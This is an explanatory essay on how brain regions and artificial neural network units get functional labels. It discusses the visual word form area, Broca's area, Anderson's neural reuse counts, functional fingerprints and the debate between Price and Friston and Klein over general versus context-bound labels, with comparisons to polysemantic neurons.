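# Cognitive ontology revision, neural reuse and polysemantic network units

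## What does it mean to say that a label uses the wrong category?

A cognitive ontology is the set of mental processes and states that a theory of the mind assumes to exist, such as memory, attention, reading and face recognition, together with the relations among them. Cognitive neuroscience needs one to specify which abilities it is trying to explain by the workings of the brain. Brain imaging shows that most brain regions are active in many tasks that the usual ontology treats as separate, and some neuroscientists and philosophers have concluded that the ontology needs revision. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of artificial neural networks, have found a similar pattern, since single units in a trained network often respond to things with nothing obvious in common. In both cases, the label a researcher gives to a region or unit fits badly, and a wrong category is one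 of several possible causes.

### A brain region and an artificial neuron

A region on the underside of the left half of the brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, is active when people read. A brain region is a patch of tissue containing many nerve cells, and researchers draw its boundaries by anatomy or by how the tissue responds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that accompany it, and "activation" in an imaging study usually means a change in that signal. Because the brain is always active, the signal during one task means little alone. Experimenters therefore use a task contrast, in which they compare the signals during two tasks and attribute the difference to whatever the first task demands and the second does not.

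The region is more active when people look at written words than when they look at checkerboards. The philosopher Klein recounts in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* that Laurent Cohen and colleagues concluded from this contrast in 2000 that the region's function was to identify visual word forms, and it became the "visual word form area". Cohen (2004) proposed more exactly that the region computes the abstract identity of letters, which stays the same whatever their size, position, font or case.

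Other contrasts did not fit this account. Klein takes several from the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston. The region is more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects, and more active when they decide what action goes with an object than when they judge its size. It is also active when they name patches of colour, and it is more active for braille words than for braille nonwords.

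Activity in this region during braille reading is weak evidence that the region treats braille letters as it treats print. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains* found more activity there in sighted people who had learned braille than in a control group. But *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* tested people blind from birth for the drop in response that normally follows a repeated stimulus. Braille letters produced this drop in other parts of the brain, notably the parietal cortex, but not in this region.

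Forward inference is the step from a task contrast to a function for the region. Reverse inference goes the other way: an experimenter sees the region active during some new task and infers that the process on the label took place. Let F be the process and R activity in the region. Reverse inference is good practice only if p(F|R), the probability of the process given the activity, is fairly high. An experiment that makes people read and watches the region gives something else, p(R|F), the probability of the activity given the process. Bayes' theorem connects them:

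p(F|R) = p(R|F) p(F) / [p(R|F) p(F) + p(R|not F) p(not F)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that the region is active in 90% of reading tasks and 40% of all other tasks, and that one task in five involves reading. Then p(F|R), the probability that a task involves reading given that the region is active, is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%. Reading nearly always activates the region, but when the region is active, the task is more likely to be something other than reading. Klein adds that forward inference is no more secure. If the region does many things, it is hard to see what justified naming it after one of them.

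An artificial neuron takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the products and passes on the sum after a simple transformation. The number it passes on is its activation, and researchers can read it exactly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs polysemantic. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, this neuron does not, as far as anyone can tell, respond to cats and cars because of a property they share. Newer networks have polysemantic neurons too. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds strongly to donuts and carrots, in a model that processes both pictures and text.

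Both kinds of inference also apply to network units. A researcher who compared the first neuron's activation on pictures of cats and landscapes would label it "cat" by forward inference. Anyone who then took a high activation as a sign that the network had detected a cat would be making a reverse inference. They would be wrong if the picture showed a car park, which also activates the neuron.

### Three senses of "cognitive ontology"

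Someone who says that a label uses the wrong category is criticizing an ontology, but researchers use "ontology" to mean different things. *What is a cognitive ontology, anyway?* (Janssen, Klein and Slors, 2017) distinguishes three senses.

In the first sense, an ontology is a proposal about which mental states and processes exist and how they are related. For example, the theory that readers decode a word by two routes, one through its sound and one through a mental dictionary, posits two processes that are both part of reading. In the second sense, which comes from data science, an ontology is a standard terminology, and it matters most when researchers pool results from many laboratories. The third sense is more abstract and concerns the general types of entity a theory allows, such as states or processes, and innate modules or learned associations.

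The reading region illustrates all three senses. There may be no such process as "visual word form identification", which would be a fault in the first sense. The second sense covers inconsistent naming. Klein calls the region the left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, while Price and Devlin (2011), in *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading*, refer to the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, so a program that sorted studies by name could easily file the same finding under two regions. An agreed vocabulary would fix that without changing anyone's theory. The third sense bears on Price and Devlin's own proposal that the region's neurons are not selectively tuned to spelling, and that representations of spelling emerge when incoming visual information interacts with predictions sent back by language areas. On their account, anyone looking for a word detector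 inside the region is looking for the wrong type of thing.

The dispute over revision is mainly about the first sense. It took its present form from imaging results of the early 2000s. Psychologists had worked out the components of tasks such as reading and naming from the behaviour of healthy people and of patients with brain damage. Imaging then showed heavy overlap between tasks that had no component in common on those models. In 2005, Price and Friston responded by proposing to describe regions by more general functions. Later, *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* warned that the usual strategies of brain mapping might be unable to find selective links between structures and functions, and called for formal ontologies of mental processes.

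The philosopher Paul Churchland had already argued for a more drastic revision in 1981. He claimed that common-sense psychology, which explains people's behaviour through their beliefs and desires, is a false theory that science will eventually replace outright. Philosophers call this view eliminative materialism. The imaging results gave would-be revisers a more empirical starting point, because they showed that particular categories did not match particular brain regions.

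### How functions map onto parts

Mental processes and brain regions don't map one to one. If they did, forward and reverse inference would both be safe. Many functions may map onto one region, which neuroscientists then call pluripotent. One function may also map onto many regions, sometimes because it needs several at once. Petersen and Fiez pointed out in 1993, for example, that nobody should expect to find a "tennis forehand area", because the stroke combines many basic operations. In other cases, different structures may each be able to support the same function, so the structure used may vary between people or occasions. This last kind of mapping is called degeneracy.

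Braille may be an example. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* suggests that the reading network is spread much more widely in blind people than in sighted readers, whose processing is localized. This is degeneracy, where different structures support the same function in different people, only if reading with the fingers and reading with the eyes are one function. Scans cannot settle whether they are, because the number of functions depends on the categories the researcher started with.

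Pluripotency and degeneracy weaken different inferences. When a region is pluripotent, its activity is poor evidence that a given process occurred. Degeneracy makes a region's inactivity poor evidence that the process did not occur, since another structure may have carried it out. It also weakens inferences from brain damage, because a patient who can still read after losing a region may have used that region to read before.

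Experimental tasks complicate the mapping further, because researchers cannot observe mental processes directly. *How to build a cognitive ontology* uses working memory as an example. Researchers measure it with the n-back task, in which participants follow a series of digits and press a button when a certain configuration appears, but also with digit-span and delayed-matching tasks, and it is debatable whether these all measure the same process. Conversely, some studies use the Wisconsin card-sorting task to measure working memory, while others use it to measure switching between tasks. Some of the apparent pluripotency of brain regions may therefore arise because researchers use different names for the same task demand, or the same name for different demands.

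### Four diagnoses of a bad fit

A label may fit badly because researchers used a flawed labelling method, chose the wrong part, used the wrong category, or wrongly assumed that the part has the same function on every occasion. These problems require different remedies.

A labelling method is the procedure for assigning a description to a part, as distinct from the vocabulary used to write the description. Price and Devlin show how the method can err with a hypothetical nerve cell that responds to a vertical line joined to a curved stroke at the bottom. Calling it a "J-detector" would be a mistake, because it responds equally well to the handle of an umbrella or the trunk of an elephant. Ordinary words for lines and curves describe this cell well, so the remedy is to test it on more things. The contrast between words and checkerboards has the same weakness, because words differ from checkerboards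 in strokes, sound and meaning all at once. Researchers did test the reading region more widely. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, which covers imaging studies of language, reports that written words activated the region less than unfamiliar pseudowords or pictures of objects did. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that the region holds abstract representations of words. For the artificial neuron, testing a wider sample of images changes the label from "cat" to "cat faces, cat legs and fronts of cars". The new label is accurate, but it is a list, and better sampling does not explain why those items should go together.

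The second diagnosis is that the categories are sound but the researcher has drawn the part's boundaries in the wrong place. Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, scanned 14 adults and 82 children as they were shown text, made-up characters, faces, objects and limbs. In some runs the participants watched for repeated images, and in others they ignored the images and watched a coloured dot. When the team mapped each brain separately, they found an area that responded most strongly to text in 13 of the adults and 70 of the children. When they averaged everyone's data on a standard brain, the area no longer appeared. At most 67.1% of adults and 25.7% of children had the area at the same point on the standard brain, and a location that responded most strongly to text in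 one person often responded most strongly to faces in another. Using a boundary from a standard brain can therefore make a region look less selective than it is.

This explains some of the misfit but probably not all of it. A region that prefers text responds more strongly to text than to other things, but it may also have other functions. Mitchell and colleagues did not test picture naming or braille reading.

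Dividing areas more finely within one brain may also help. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space*, a high-resolution study of 19 people, found three subareas of the visual word form area in the left hemisphere. Wang, Dubarry and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations*, asked why the area also responds to speech, and again used the drop in response to a repeated stimulus. If the same nerve cells handled both forms of a word, seeing "table" should reduce the response to hearing it, whereas if separate cells handled print and speech, only repetition in the same form should reduce the response. The team found reductions for print after print and for speech after speech, both in fMRI and in recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients. They concluded that the area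 holds distinct populations for print and speech, which would mean that the single label failed because it covered two parts.

The equivalent remedy for the artificial neuron is to stop labelling single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies superposition as one cause of polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a pattern across many neurons. "Cat" and "car" might then be good labels for two such patterns that share a neuron.

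The third diagnosis, that a label uses the wrong category, applies when the tests were thorough and the boundaries sensible, but nothing in the system corresponds to the category. The remedy is a new category. Price and Friston's candidate for the reading region was "sensorimotor integration". For networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows that some concepts may have no human name, so a neuron could look incoherent only because its observers lack the word. Somebody might suggest, for instance, that the cat-and-car neuron responds to pairs of round spots, such as eyes and headlights. This is easy to test, since the neuron should then also respond to owls and spectacles, but it doesn't explain the response to cat legs. Such tests are essential because an inventive observer can find something in common between almost any two pictures. Still, *Zoom In* reports that many neurons that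 looked mysterious at first turned out to have a simple explanation, and it treats polysemantic neurons as the exception.

Lastly, the label may be right only on some occasions. Chauhan, McCook and White (2024), in *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area*, located word-responsive regions in each of 16 adults and gave the participants different tasks with the same characters. The regions responded more to letters than to unfamiliar characters even when people ignored both, and reading raised the response to words further. Price and Devlin cite cases where the response to words can exceed the response to consonant strings during passive viewing, but the order can reverse in a demanding task where people watch for repeats. If the function varies in this way, the label should include the circumstances. For example, the region does one thing when it interacts with language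 areas to process a printed word and another when it interacts with different areas.

The artificial neuron fits this diagnosis less well. It applies the same weights to its inputs for every image, so its operation never changes, but which other neurons are active with it can change. If neurons for fur and whiskers are also active, later layers may use its output as evidence of a cat, and if neurons for wheels are active, as evidence of a car. The label would have to include which other neurons matter.

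Researchers who tie a label to a context also need a way to decide when two contexts are the same, and Klein shows that they disagree about this even when they study the same contrast. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found a region that responded more to faces than to houses and took the difference as support for a specialized face module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast but assumed that recognizing faces and recognizing houses are two varieties of one process, so they interpreted the difference as variation within that process.

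## How many functions does one brain region serve?

The region that responds to written words might be exceptional. To learn how versatile brain regions usually are, researchers can pool many imaging experiments and count the kinds of task that activate each region. In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) used such counts to argue that most regions serve many purposes, and that evolution explains why. Neural reuse is the thesis that circuits established for one purpose commonly acquire others, often without losing the first. This can happen without brain injury, and the circuit itself may hardly change, because new connections to other circuits can be enough.

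### Predictions from evolution

Anderson's version of the thesis is the massive redeployment hypothesis. Its premise is that when a new ability evolves, natural selection often favours reusing existing circuits over developing new ones. Anderson derives three predictions that distinguish this hypothesis from the view that each new ability came with its own dedicated circuits.

If abilities share circuits, a typical region should be active in many kinds of task, rather than the few expected of a dedicated circuit. Regions that evolved earlier should also have more uses, because more abilities have evolved since they appeared. Recently evolved abilities should use more regions, spread further apart, because they have more existing circuits to draw on and there is little reason for the useful ones to be close together. Dedicated circuits should stay close together, because long connections use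 energy.

### Testing the predictions

Anderson and his students built NICAM, a database of 2,603 fMRI studies from 824 journal articles. Each study used a task contrast in healthy adults, and the database listed the locations of the 21,553 activations these contrasts produced.

To count each brain region's uses, Anderson sorted experiments into eleven task domains: action execution, action inhibition, action observation, vision, audition, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. He excluded experiments that belonged to more than one domain and activations too far from the centre of any region, which left 1,469 experiments with 10,701 activations. He then divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in two ways.

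| | 66 large regions | 998 small regions |
|---|---|---|
| Active in at least one domain | 66 | 968 |
| Active in two or more domains | 65 (98.5%) | 889 (91.8%) |
| Average number of domains per active region | 9.09 | 4.32 |

A typical large region was therefore active in nine of the eleven domains. Anderson reports the same pattern for the small regions, nearly all of which have more than one use, but the average number of domains falls by half. The counts alone cannot distinguish between two possible reasons for this drop. A large region may contain several more specialized ones, or the small regions, with only about eleven activations each on average, may have had too few to reveal every domain in which they take part.

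Some theories predict reuse only for circuits that control movement or perception. For example, understanding the word "kick" might reuse a circuit that moves the leg. Anderson found 196 small regions that were inactive in all the action and perception tasks, and 143 of them (73%) were active in at least two of the other six domains. If this overlap shows reuse, then reuse is not limited to circuits for movement and perception.

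The prediction about age was harder to test because neuroscientists do not agree on which regions are older. Anderson assumed that areas at the back of the brain are older than those at the front, which he called an oversimplification. In a smaller set of experiments he published in 2007, the correlation between how far forward a region lies and the number of tasks that activated it was -0.412. In the larger set, the correlation between position and number of domains was -0.312. As predicted, regions further forward tended to have fewer uses, but both correlations are modest. Position accounts for about 17% of the variation in the first case and 10% in the second. Anderson still found the correlations striking because, under traditional theories, the visual areas at the back should be the most specialized.

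Other evidence fits the traditional expectation better. *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions* measured how much a region's immediate neighbours in the brain's network differed from one another, as an indicator of the region's functional diversity. In two datasets, these differences were larger in the frontoparietal network, which is active in many kinds of demanding task, than in visual, auditory and sensorimotor regions. The measure is indirect, since people were scanned at rest, but the result casts doubt on a simple decline in diversity from the back of the brain to the front.

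Anderson first tested the prediction about scatter by comparing language with visual perception and attention. Language tasks activated more regions, and those regions were more widely spread. A larger study in 2008 ranked eight domains from most to least scattered: language, reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. Language is the clearest case of a recently evolved ability, so its place at the top supports the hypothesis. The rest of the ranking is weaker support, because only seven of the 28 pairs of domains differed significantly, and all seven involved language or attention. Emotion also ranked above visual perception, although it did not evolve recently in humans.

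If domains such as reading and reasoning use many of the same regions, something else must explain how they differ. Anderson looked at which regions tended to be active together and found that each domain had its own pattern of co-activation, even where the regions overlapped. On his account, the brain gets different abilities from shared regions by combining them differently.

Misclassified experiments could also produce overlap. If researchers often file memory experiments under language, a region that serves only memory will appear to serve both. Anderson accepts that cognitive scientists are "pretty bad" at categorizing their experiments, but he argues that this would not explain the results on age and scatter. He and Tony Chemero also used a clustering method to look for a different grouping of the experiments without overlapping activations, and they found none. The analysis was unpublished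 when Anderson reported it, and it leaves open whether another grouping would reduce the overlap.

### Workings and uses

A region that is active in nine domains might perform the same operation in all of them. Anderson borrows the philosopher Vincent Bergeron's distinction between a circuit's "working", the low-level operation it performs, and its "uses", the higher-level tasks it serves.

The left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, may contain a circuit that serves more than one function. Electrical stimulation of one site there disrupted both calculation and people's awareness of their own fingers. Another team used magnetic pulses from outside the skull to disrupt finger awareness and number comparison. Brian Butterworth proposes that the circuits for the two skills come to overlap because children count on their fingers. Marcie Penner-Wilger and Anderson suggest that the circuit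 provides something useful for both, such as an ordered set of places to store information. If they are right, storage is the circuit's working, and finger awareness and number comparison are two of its uses.

Anderson infers from the scatter results that the workings of brain regions are relatively fixed. Language draws on widely separated regions. If any small patch of cortex could easily take on almost any operation, a new ability such as language could have developed in neighbouring patches, which would save the energy that long connections need. The scatter suggests that language instead needed particular circuits and had to use them where they were, so something about each circuit must limit what it can do. This argument depends on the evidence for scatter, and it does not establish what the limit is. Anderson allows that the fixed property could be the way a circuit responds over time,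 with no single computation behind all its uses.

The distinction between a region's uses and its working matters for labels because vision researchers tend to give regions visual functions, and memory researchers tend to give them memory functions. If neural reuse is widespread, each group will at best discover one of a region's uses. "Visual word form area" would then name a use, and to find the region's working, researchers would have to compare reading with everything else the region does.

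Anderson admits that his hypothesis lacks a model of how reuse happens. He has compared it to programmers reusing components, but a computer can copy a component for each task, while the brain must use the same physical circuit. It is unclear how one circuit could serve several tasks without confusion, or how it could handle different kinds of information. Anderson's best illustration of how a circuit might handle different kinds of information is a sorting procedure, which can often sort letters as easily as numbers.

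### Skills too recent to have evolved

Evolution cannot have produced circuits for reading, because writing is only a few thousand years old. In his neuronal recycling hypothesis, Stanislas Dehaene proposes that a cultural skill like this depends on a "neuronal niche", a set of circuits whose structure already suits most of what the skill requires. Learning then adapts those circuits.

If people share the same built-in biases, a learned skill should use roughly the same part of the brain in everyone. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen point out that the visual word form area has a similar location in readers of different languages and scripts, although its exact position varied between people in the scans by Mitchell and colleagues. The skill should also have features that suit the circuits available. Anderson cites work by Mark Changizi and colleagues, who found that writing systems average about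 three strokes per character and that certain line junctions, such as T and Y shapes, occur with consistent frequencies.

Under both hypotheses, old circuits take on new uses, but massive redeployment happens over evolution and neuronal recycling happens within a lifetime. Recycling may also disrupt a circuit's earlier functions. The further a new skill is from what the circuit already does, the harder the skill is to learn and the more likely this disruption becomes.

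Dehaene's view also assumes less about a circuit than Anderson's does, because a region could perform several operations and still be better suited to reading than other regions. The word area's similar location across readers is therefore evidence of a bias toward reading, but it does not show that the region performs one fixed operation.

### Functional fingerprints

A single word is a poor description of a region that has many uses. Anderson (2015), in *Précis of After Phrenology*, recommends describing brain function along many dimensions. A functional fingerprint does this by recording a region's activity across task domains.

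Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, used 1,138 experiments from NICAM, again in eleven domains, though with a slightly different set. For each region, they calculated the share of activations that came from each domain, correcting for differences in the number of experiments per domain. In the left inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, language accounted for 34% of activations. Explicit memory, working memory and reasoning accounted for 12% each, and the other domains for between 0 and 7% each.

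They then reduced each profile to one number. If pᵢ is the share of domain i and k is the number of domains, the unevenness of the profile is

DV = √[Σ(pᵢ − 1/k)² / k]

The diversity score is 1 − DV/DVmax, where DVmax is the largest possible DV. It runs from 0, when every activation comes from one domain, to 1, when all domains have equal shares. For the left inferior temporal cortex, DV is about 0.089 and its maximum with eleven domains is about 0.287, so diversity is 1 − 0.089/0.287, or about 0.69. Anderson and Pessoa give 0.70, which was also the average for large regions.

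Diversity scores varied widely. The right inferior parietal cortex scored 0.89 and the left superior frontal cortex 0.88, while the right transverse temporal cortex, which handles sound, scored 0.36. When Anderson and Pessoa divided the brain more finely, the smaller regions averaged 0.52. Only two of the 595 small regions with enough data scored zero, and both were active only in tasks where people carried out actions.

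Some of this variation may come from the number of experiments available. A region active in five experiments, each from a single domain, cannot score above about 0.65, however varied its functions are. Regions with more experiments tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.50 for large regions and 0.46 for small ones. More versatile regions should be active more often, so the correlation does not prove that the scores are wrong. But Anderson and Pessoa say they do not know whether more data would raise the scores and make the regions look more alike.

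They also calculated what a fingerprint implies for reverse inference. They gave each domain an equal prior probability of 1/11, or about 9%, and calculated how much activity in a region raised the probability of the domain most common there. On average, activity multiplied that probability by 3.14 for large regions, to about 29%, and by 4.45 for small ones, to about 40%. The best guess is therefore still more likely to be wrong than right, even for small regions.

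Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, extended the method from regions to whole networks. They again found that diversity "varied considerably" across the brain. They also measured assortativity, the degree to which the regions in a network have similar fingerprints, and found that some networks consist of similar regions and others of quite different ones. A network's fingerprint therefore may not describe its members. The method is also limited because a fingerprint presupposes the task domains used to make it.

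### Activation and necessity

A region may be active during a task that people could do equally well without it, so a task contrast cannot show that the region is necessary. To show that, researchers need to interfere with the region or study people who have lost it. The experiments on the angular gyrus meet this standard for finger awareness and number. The average of nine domains per region counts only activation, so the number of domains for which a typical region is necessary could be much lower.

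Studies of brain damage have led some researchers to the opposite conclusion from Anderson's. Some patients lose one ability and keep another, while other patients show the reverse. Max Coltheart treats the existence of anatomical modules, separate pieces of brain tissue that each serve one function, as a basic assumption of such research. Anderson replies that damage to a system without modules can also cause specific losses, as David Plaut showed in 1995. He adds that patients with only one deficit are rare, and that even some famous cases had several.

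These replies show that the patient evidence is compatible with neural reuse, but they do not confirm it. Damage often covers a large area, so a patient with several deficits may have lost several neighbouring specialized regions.

### Broca's area

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is one of Anderson's main examples of a region with many uses. Neuroscientists have associated it with speech since 1861, but experiments have also found it active when people prepare movements, recognize or imitate actions, and listen to music. Russell Poldrack analysed 3,222 imaging studies in 2006 and found that non-language tasks activated the area more often than language tasks. The most diverse small region in Anderson and Pessoa's study, with a score of 0.79, was also in this part of the brain.

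Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, offer a different explanation. They scanned 40 adults who read sentences and lists of made-up words, then said whether a particular word had appeared. Sentences should produce more activity than the lists in tissue that processes language, while the lists, which were harder to remember, should produce more in tissue that responds to mental effort of any kind. The team used these two contrasts to pick out voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures separately, in each person. They then measured how these voxels responded in six other tasks, each done by 13 to 16 people, which covered arithmetic, working memory and the suppression of habitual responses.

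Each kind of tissue, language-selective and effort-responsive, appeared in at least 90% of the participants. The effort-responsive tissue lay both in front of and behind the language-selective tissue. It generally responded more to the harder version of a task, whether the task used words, numbers or locations, while the language-selective tissue mostly did not.

The separation was cleaner in Brodmann area 45, the front half of Broca's area, than in area 44, the back half. In area 45, the language voxels did not respond significantly more to the harder version of any of the six tasks. In area 44, they did for verbal working memory, in which people held digits in mind, and for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore its meaning. The difference was 0.28% of the signal in both tasks, close to the 0.32% difference between sentences and made-up words. Since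 both tasks involve words or digits, people may have been using language to do them, but the result could also mean that this tissue has uses outside language.

Six tasks cannot cover everything a region might do. Peter Hagoort, who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the language-selective part might also play a role in music perception, which the team had not tested.

Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, conclude that the area's boundary does not mark a real unit. They accept that Broca's area as a whole contributes causally to many mental functions. But one part belongs to a language network and another to the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that work together on many kinds of demanding tasks. They want researchers to restate claims about Broca's area as claims about these parts. On their view, the label "language area" described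 something real but had the wrong boundary.

### How averaging can create overlap

The case against pooled studies applies beyond Broca's area. As with the visual word form area, one point on the standard brain can belong to different functional areas in different people. Suppose it falls inside the language area in Ann's brain and inside the multiple-demand area in Ben's. Averaging the two brains will show activity there for both sentences and arithmetic, even if no tissue in either brain responds to both. *METHODOLOGICAL foundation*, by Fedorenko's laboratory (EvLab), says that averaging therefore has low functional resolution and recommends analysing each person separately.

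This objection applies to Anderson's counts, because they combine coordinates from many studies and many people. Dividing the cortex into 998 regions does not remove the problem. If two people's language areas are a centimetre apart, even a small region on the standard brain will collect activations from different tissue in each of them. *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* also pooled published results, and it associated Broca's area with both a language network and networks shared with other domains. This finding is consistent with both Anderson's and Fedorenko's views, because pooled data cannot show whether the same tissue belongs to both kinds of network or two neighbouring pieces belong to one each.

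Even within individuals, Fedorenko and colleagues found tissue that took part in arithmetic, spatial memory and several other tasks, so averaging across people cannot explain its range. It is less clear whether this is neural reuse in Anderson's sense. A region that responds to difficulty in every domain would have a very diverse fingerprint, even though a single description might cover everything it does. Anderson could treat that description as a clue to how the region works, but the diverse fingerprint would not show that a circuit had acquired new purposes during evolution.

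Studies of many tasks in the same people are better than pooled coordinates for testing how many functions a region serves. *Subject-specific segregation of functional territories based on deep phenotyping* found that functional maps were consistent within each person and somewhat less consistent between people. Within the language network, the profiles of particular territories still generalized from one participant to another. People may therefore share functional territories that do not line up exactly on a standard brain.

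Two 2026 studies strengthen the case for mapping individuals. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and lists of made-up words under six conditions, from passive reading to answering questions about meaning. Comparing responses to sentences and lists picked out the same voxels in every condition, but the locations of those voxels differed from person to person. Tasks that required more thought about meaning raised the language network's response somewhat. The multiple-demand network responded to sentences and lists alike whenever there was a task to do. *A language network in the individualized functional connectomes* used each person's functional connectome, a map of which parts of the brain rise and fall in activity together, to look for the language network in over 1,000 people doing arbitrary tasks. Both studies support the existence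 of a stable language network in individual brains, but they don't settle whether the network has other uses, because the first used only reading tasks and the second identified the network by its connections.

Mapping each person separately may still not give researchers one fixed set of parts to label. Salehi, Greene and colleagues (2020), in *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual*, used fMRI data to divide the brain into functional units and found that the units' definitions changed with the task, even within one person. The language voxels stayed in place across six reading conditions, a much narrower range of tasks than the eleven domains in Anderson's counts.

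## Should a region get one general label or a different one in each context?

Mapping each brain separately may remove some of the overlap between tasks, but some regions will probably still have several uses. A researcher can give such a region one label general enough to cover all its uses, or a different label in each context. Price and Friston argued for general labels in 2005. Klein replied in 2012 that a label covering everything a region does may convey very little, and proposed tying labels to contexts instead.

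### One function for every activation

Price and Friston's example was the left posterior lateral fusiform region, or visual word form area, which is active in many tasks besides reading. They blamed the difficulty of labelling it on the list of functions that researchers were choosing from, rather than concluding that brain imaging cannot assign functions to regions.

According to Klein, they found two faults in that list. First, it lacked sufficiently general functions. For any region, they wanted researchers to look for a "function that explains all patterns of activation", and identifying word forms cannot explain a response to patches of colour. Second, it included specific functions that no single region performs. In their view, the brain processes written words only when early visual stages interact with later reading stages. The fusiform region takes part in that interaction, but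 naming it after word recognition attributes to it alone a function that several regions perform together.

All the tasks that activate the region seem to require combining perceptual and motor information. Someone reading aloud, for instance, has to use the sight of a word to produce speech movements, and someone naming a colour has to use the sight of the colour to produce its spoken name. Price and Friston therefore proposed that the region's function is sensorimotor integration. Under this description, the region does the same thing in every task and is no longer pluripotent.

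They held that a region can perform several functions, depending on which areas it interacts with, but that its fixed anatomical connections limit the range. A good label would cover that range. If every region had one, researchers could describe any task as a combination of regional operations. They could also predict which operation is taking place from activity in a region, and where activity should appear for a given operation.

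Klein explains the appeal of this idea with a computer routine for the Fourier transform, which converts a signal from a description in time or space into one in terms of the frequencies it contains, or the reverse. An image-compression program uses the routine to find high-frequency components that it can discard without spoiling the picture, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. Anyone who labelled the routine by its role in each program would conclude that it had many functions, even though it performs the same conversion every time. Whether it counts as pluripotent depends on how generally one describes it, and Price and Friston expected the same to be true of brain regions.

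### What a general label leaves out

Klein agrees that the fusiform region integrates perceptual and motor information, but he objects that this description fits too many other regions. Price and Friston acknowledge that it fits some others, and Klein thinks it fits nearly all of the cortex at some level of description. The label therefore cannot explain why reading activates this region rather than another. It also undermines half of the two-way prediction, because a researcher who knows that a task requires sensorimotor integration still cannot tell where to expect activity.

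A label as broad as "sensorimotor integration" is of little use for testing theories. If the region identified word forms, activity there during a new task would count against any theory on which the task had nothing to do with word forms. Klein finds it hard to think of a theory that evidence of "sensorimotor integration" would count against. In reverse inference, the probability that a task engages the function given activity in the region, p(F|R), is now 1, but the probability before the scan, p(F), was already close to 1.

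An example shows the trade-off between reliability and information. Suppose researchers are studying eight equally common types of task, and a region is equally active in all of them. They see activity in the region and use its label to guess the task. We can measure what they learn in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities.

| Task types the label covers | How often it is right | Information when right |
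|---|---|---|
| 8 | always | log₂(8/8) = 0 bits |
| 2 | a quarter of the time | log₂(8/2) = 2 bits |
| 1 | an eighth of the time | log₂(8/1) = 3 bits |

The broadest label for a region is always correct but uninformative. Narrower labels are more informative when they are correct, but researchers cannot tell when that is from the region's activity alone.

The broadest label scores zero only because the example contains no tasks that leave the region inactive. If we added eight such tasks, a label that covered exactly the original eight would halve the possibilities and convey 1 bit. The more tasks a general label excludes, the more informative it is. In Anderson's counts, a typical large region is active in nine of eleven task domains. If the domains were equally common, a label that fitted exactly those nine would convey about 0.3 bits. For a small region active in four domains, an exact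 label would convey about 1.5 bits. "Sensorimotor integration" would convey less than these amounts if it also applied to tasks in which the region is inactive.

A defender of Price and Friston might say that the label is only a placeholder, which later research will make more exact. Klein replies with the example of a diesel truck. Most of the time, its pistons compress fuel and air until they ignite, and pass the power to the crankshaft, which drives the wheels. When the driver uses an engine brake, the pistons take power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. The ignition system and valve timing determine which job the pistons do. Both jobs are easy to understand, but Klein thinks the most general description covering them would be that a piston speeds up the truck, slows it down or keeps its speed steady, and that description fits everything else under the hood too.

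The piston example does not show that general labels must be vague, because there is a better general description of what a piston does. It transfers energy between the gas in the cylinder and the crankshaft. This description covers both of the piston's jobs and is false of the radiator and the fuel pump. The general description of the Fourier routine likewise rules out sorting a list or adding up a column of numbers. Klein's more careful claim, that nothing guarantees a useful label at the most general level, still holds. For example, a mechanic cannot tell from even the better description of the piston whether the truck is speeding up or slowing down.

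Researchers have since suggested that the fusiform region has a narrower function, linking visual form with sound and meaning. For example, a reader who sees "acne" and "acre" must use one small stroke to tell a skin condition from a measure of land. This narrower label rules out more than "sensorimotor integration" does, and it fits picture naming as well as reading. But it does not obviously cover the activation seen when people read braille by touch, which Price and Friston wanted to explain. Some researchers might accept this gap because the braille evidence is weak, but they would be giving up the requirement that one function explain every activation.

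### Could a computational label be both general and precise?

A piston is better described by what it does to its inputs than by the purposes this serves. Anderson would call this a description of its working rather than its use. A label for a brain region could similarly specify the computation the region performs.

Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, argues for labels of this kind because he wants a region's function to explain its structure. Anatomists had long known, for example, that a fatty layer called myelin covers some nerve fibres, with gaps at intervals. In 1949, Huxley and Stämpfli showed that this arrangement makes signals travel faster, which explained both the layer and the gaps. A very general function cannot explain structure like this. According to one theory, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, predicts sequences. Rathkopf objects that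 Friston and others attribute almost the same function to the whole brain, so even if the theory is true, it doesn't explain the intricate layering that sets the hippocampus apart from other regions.

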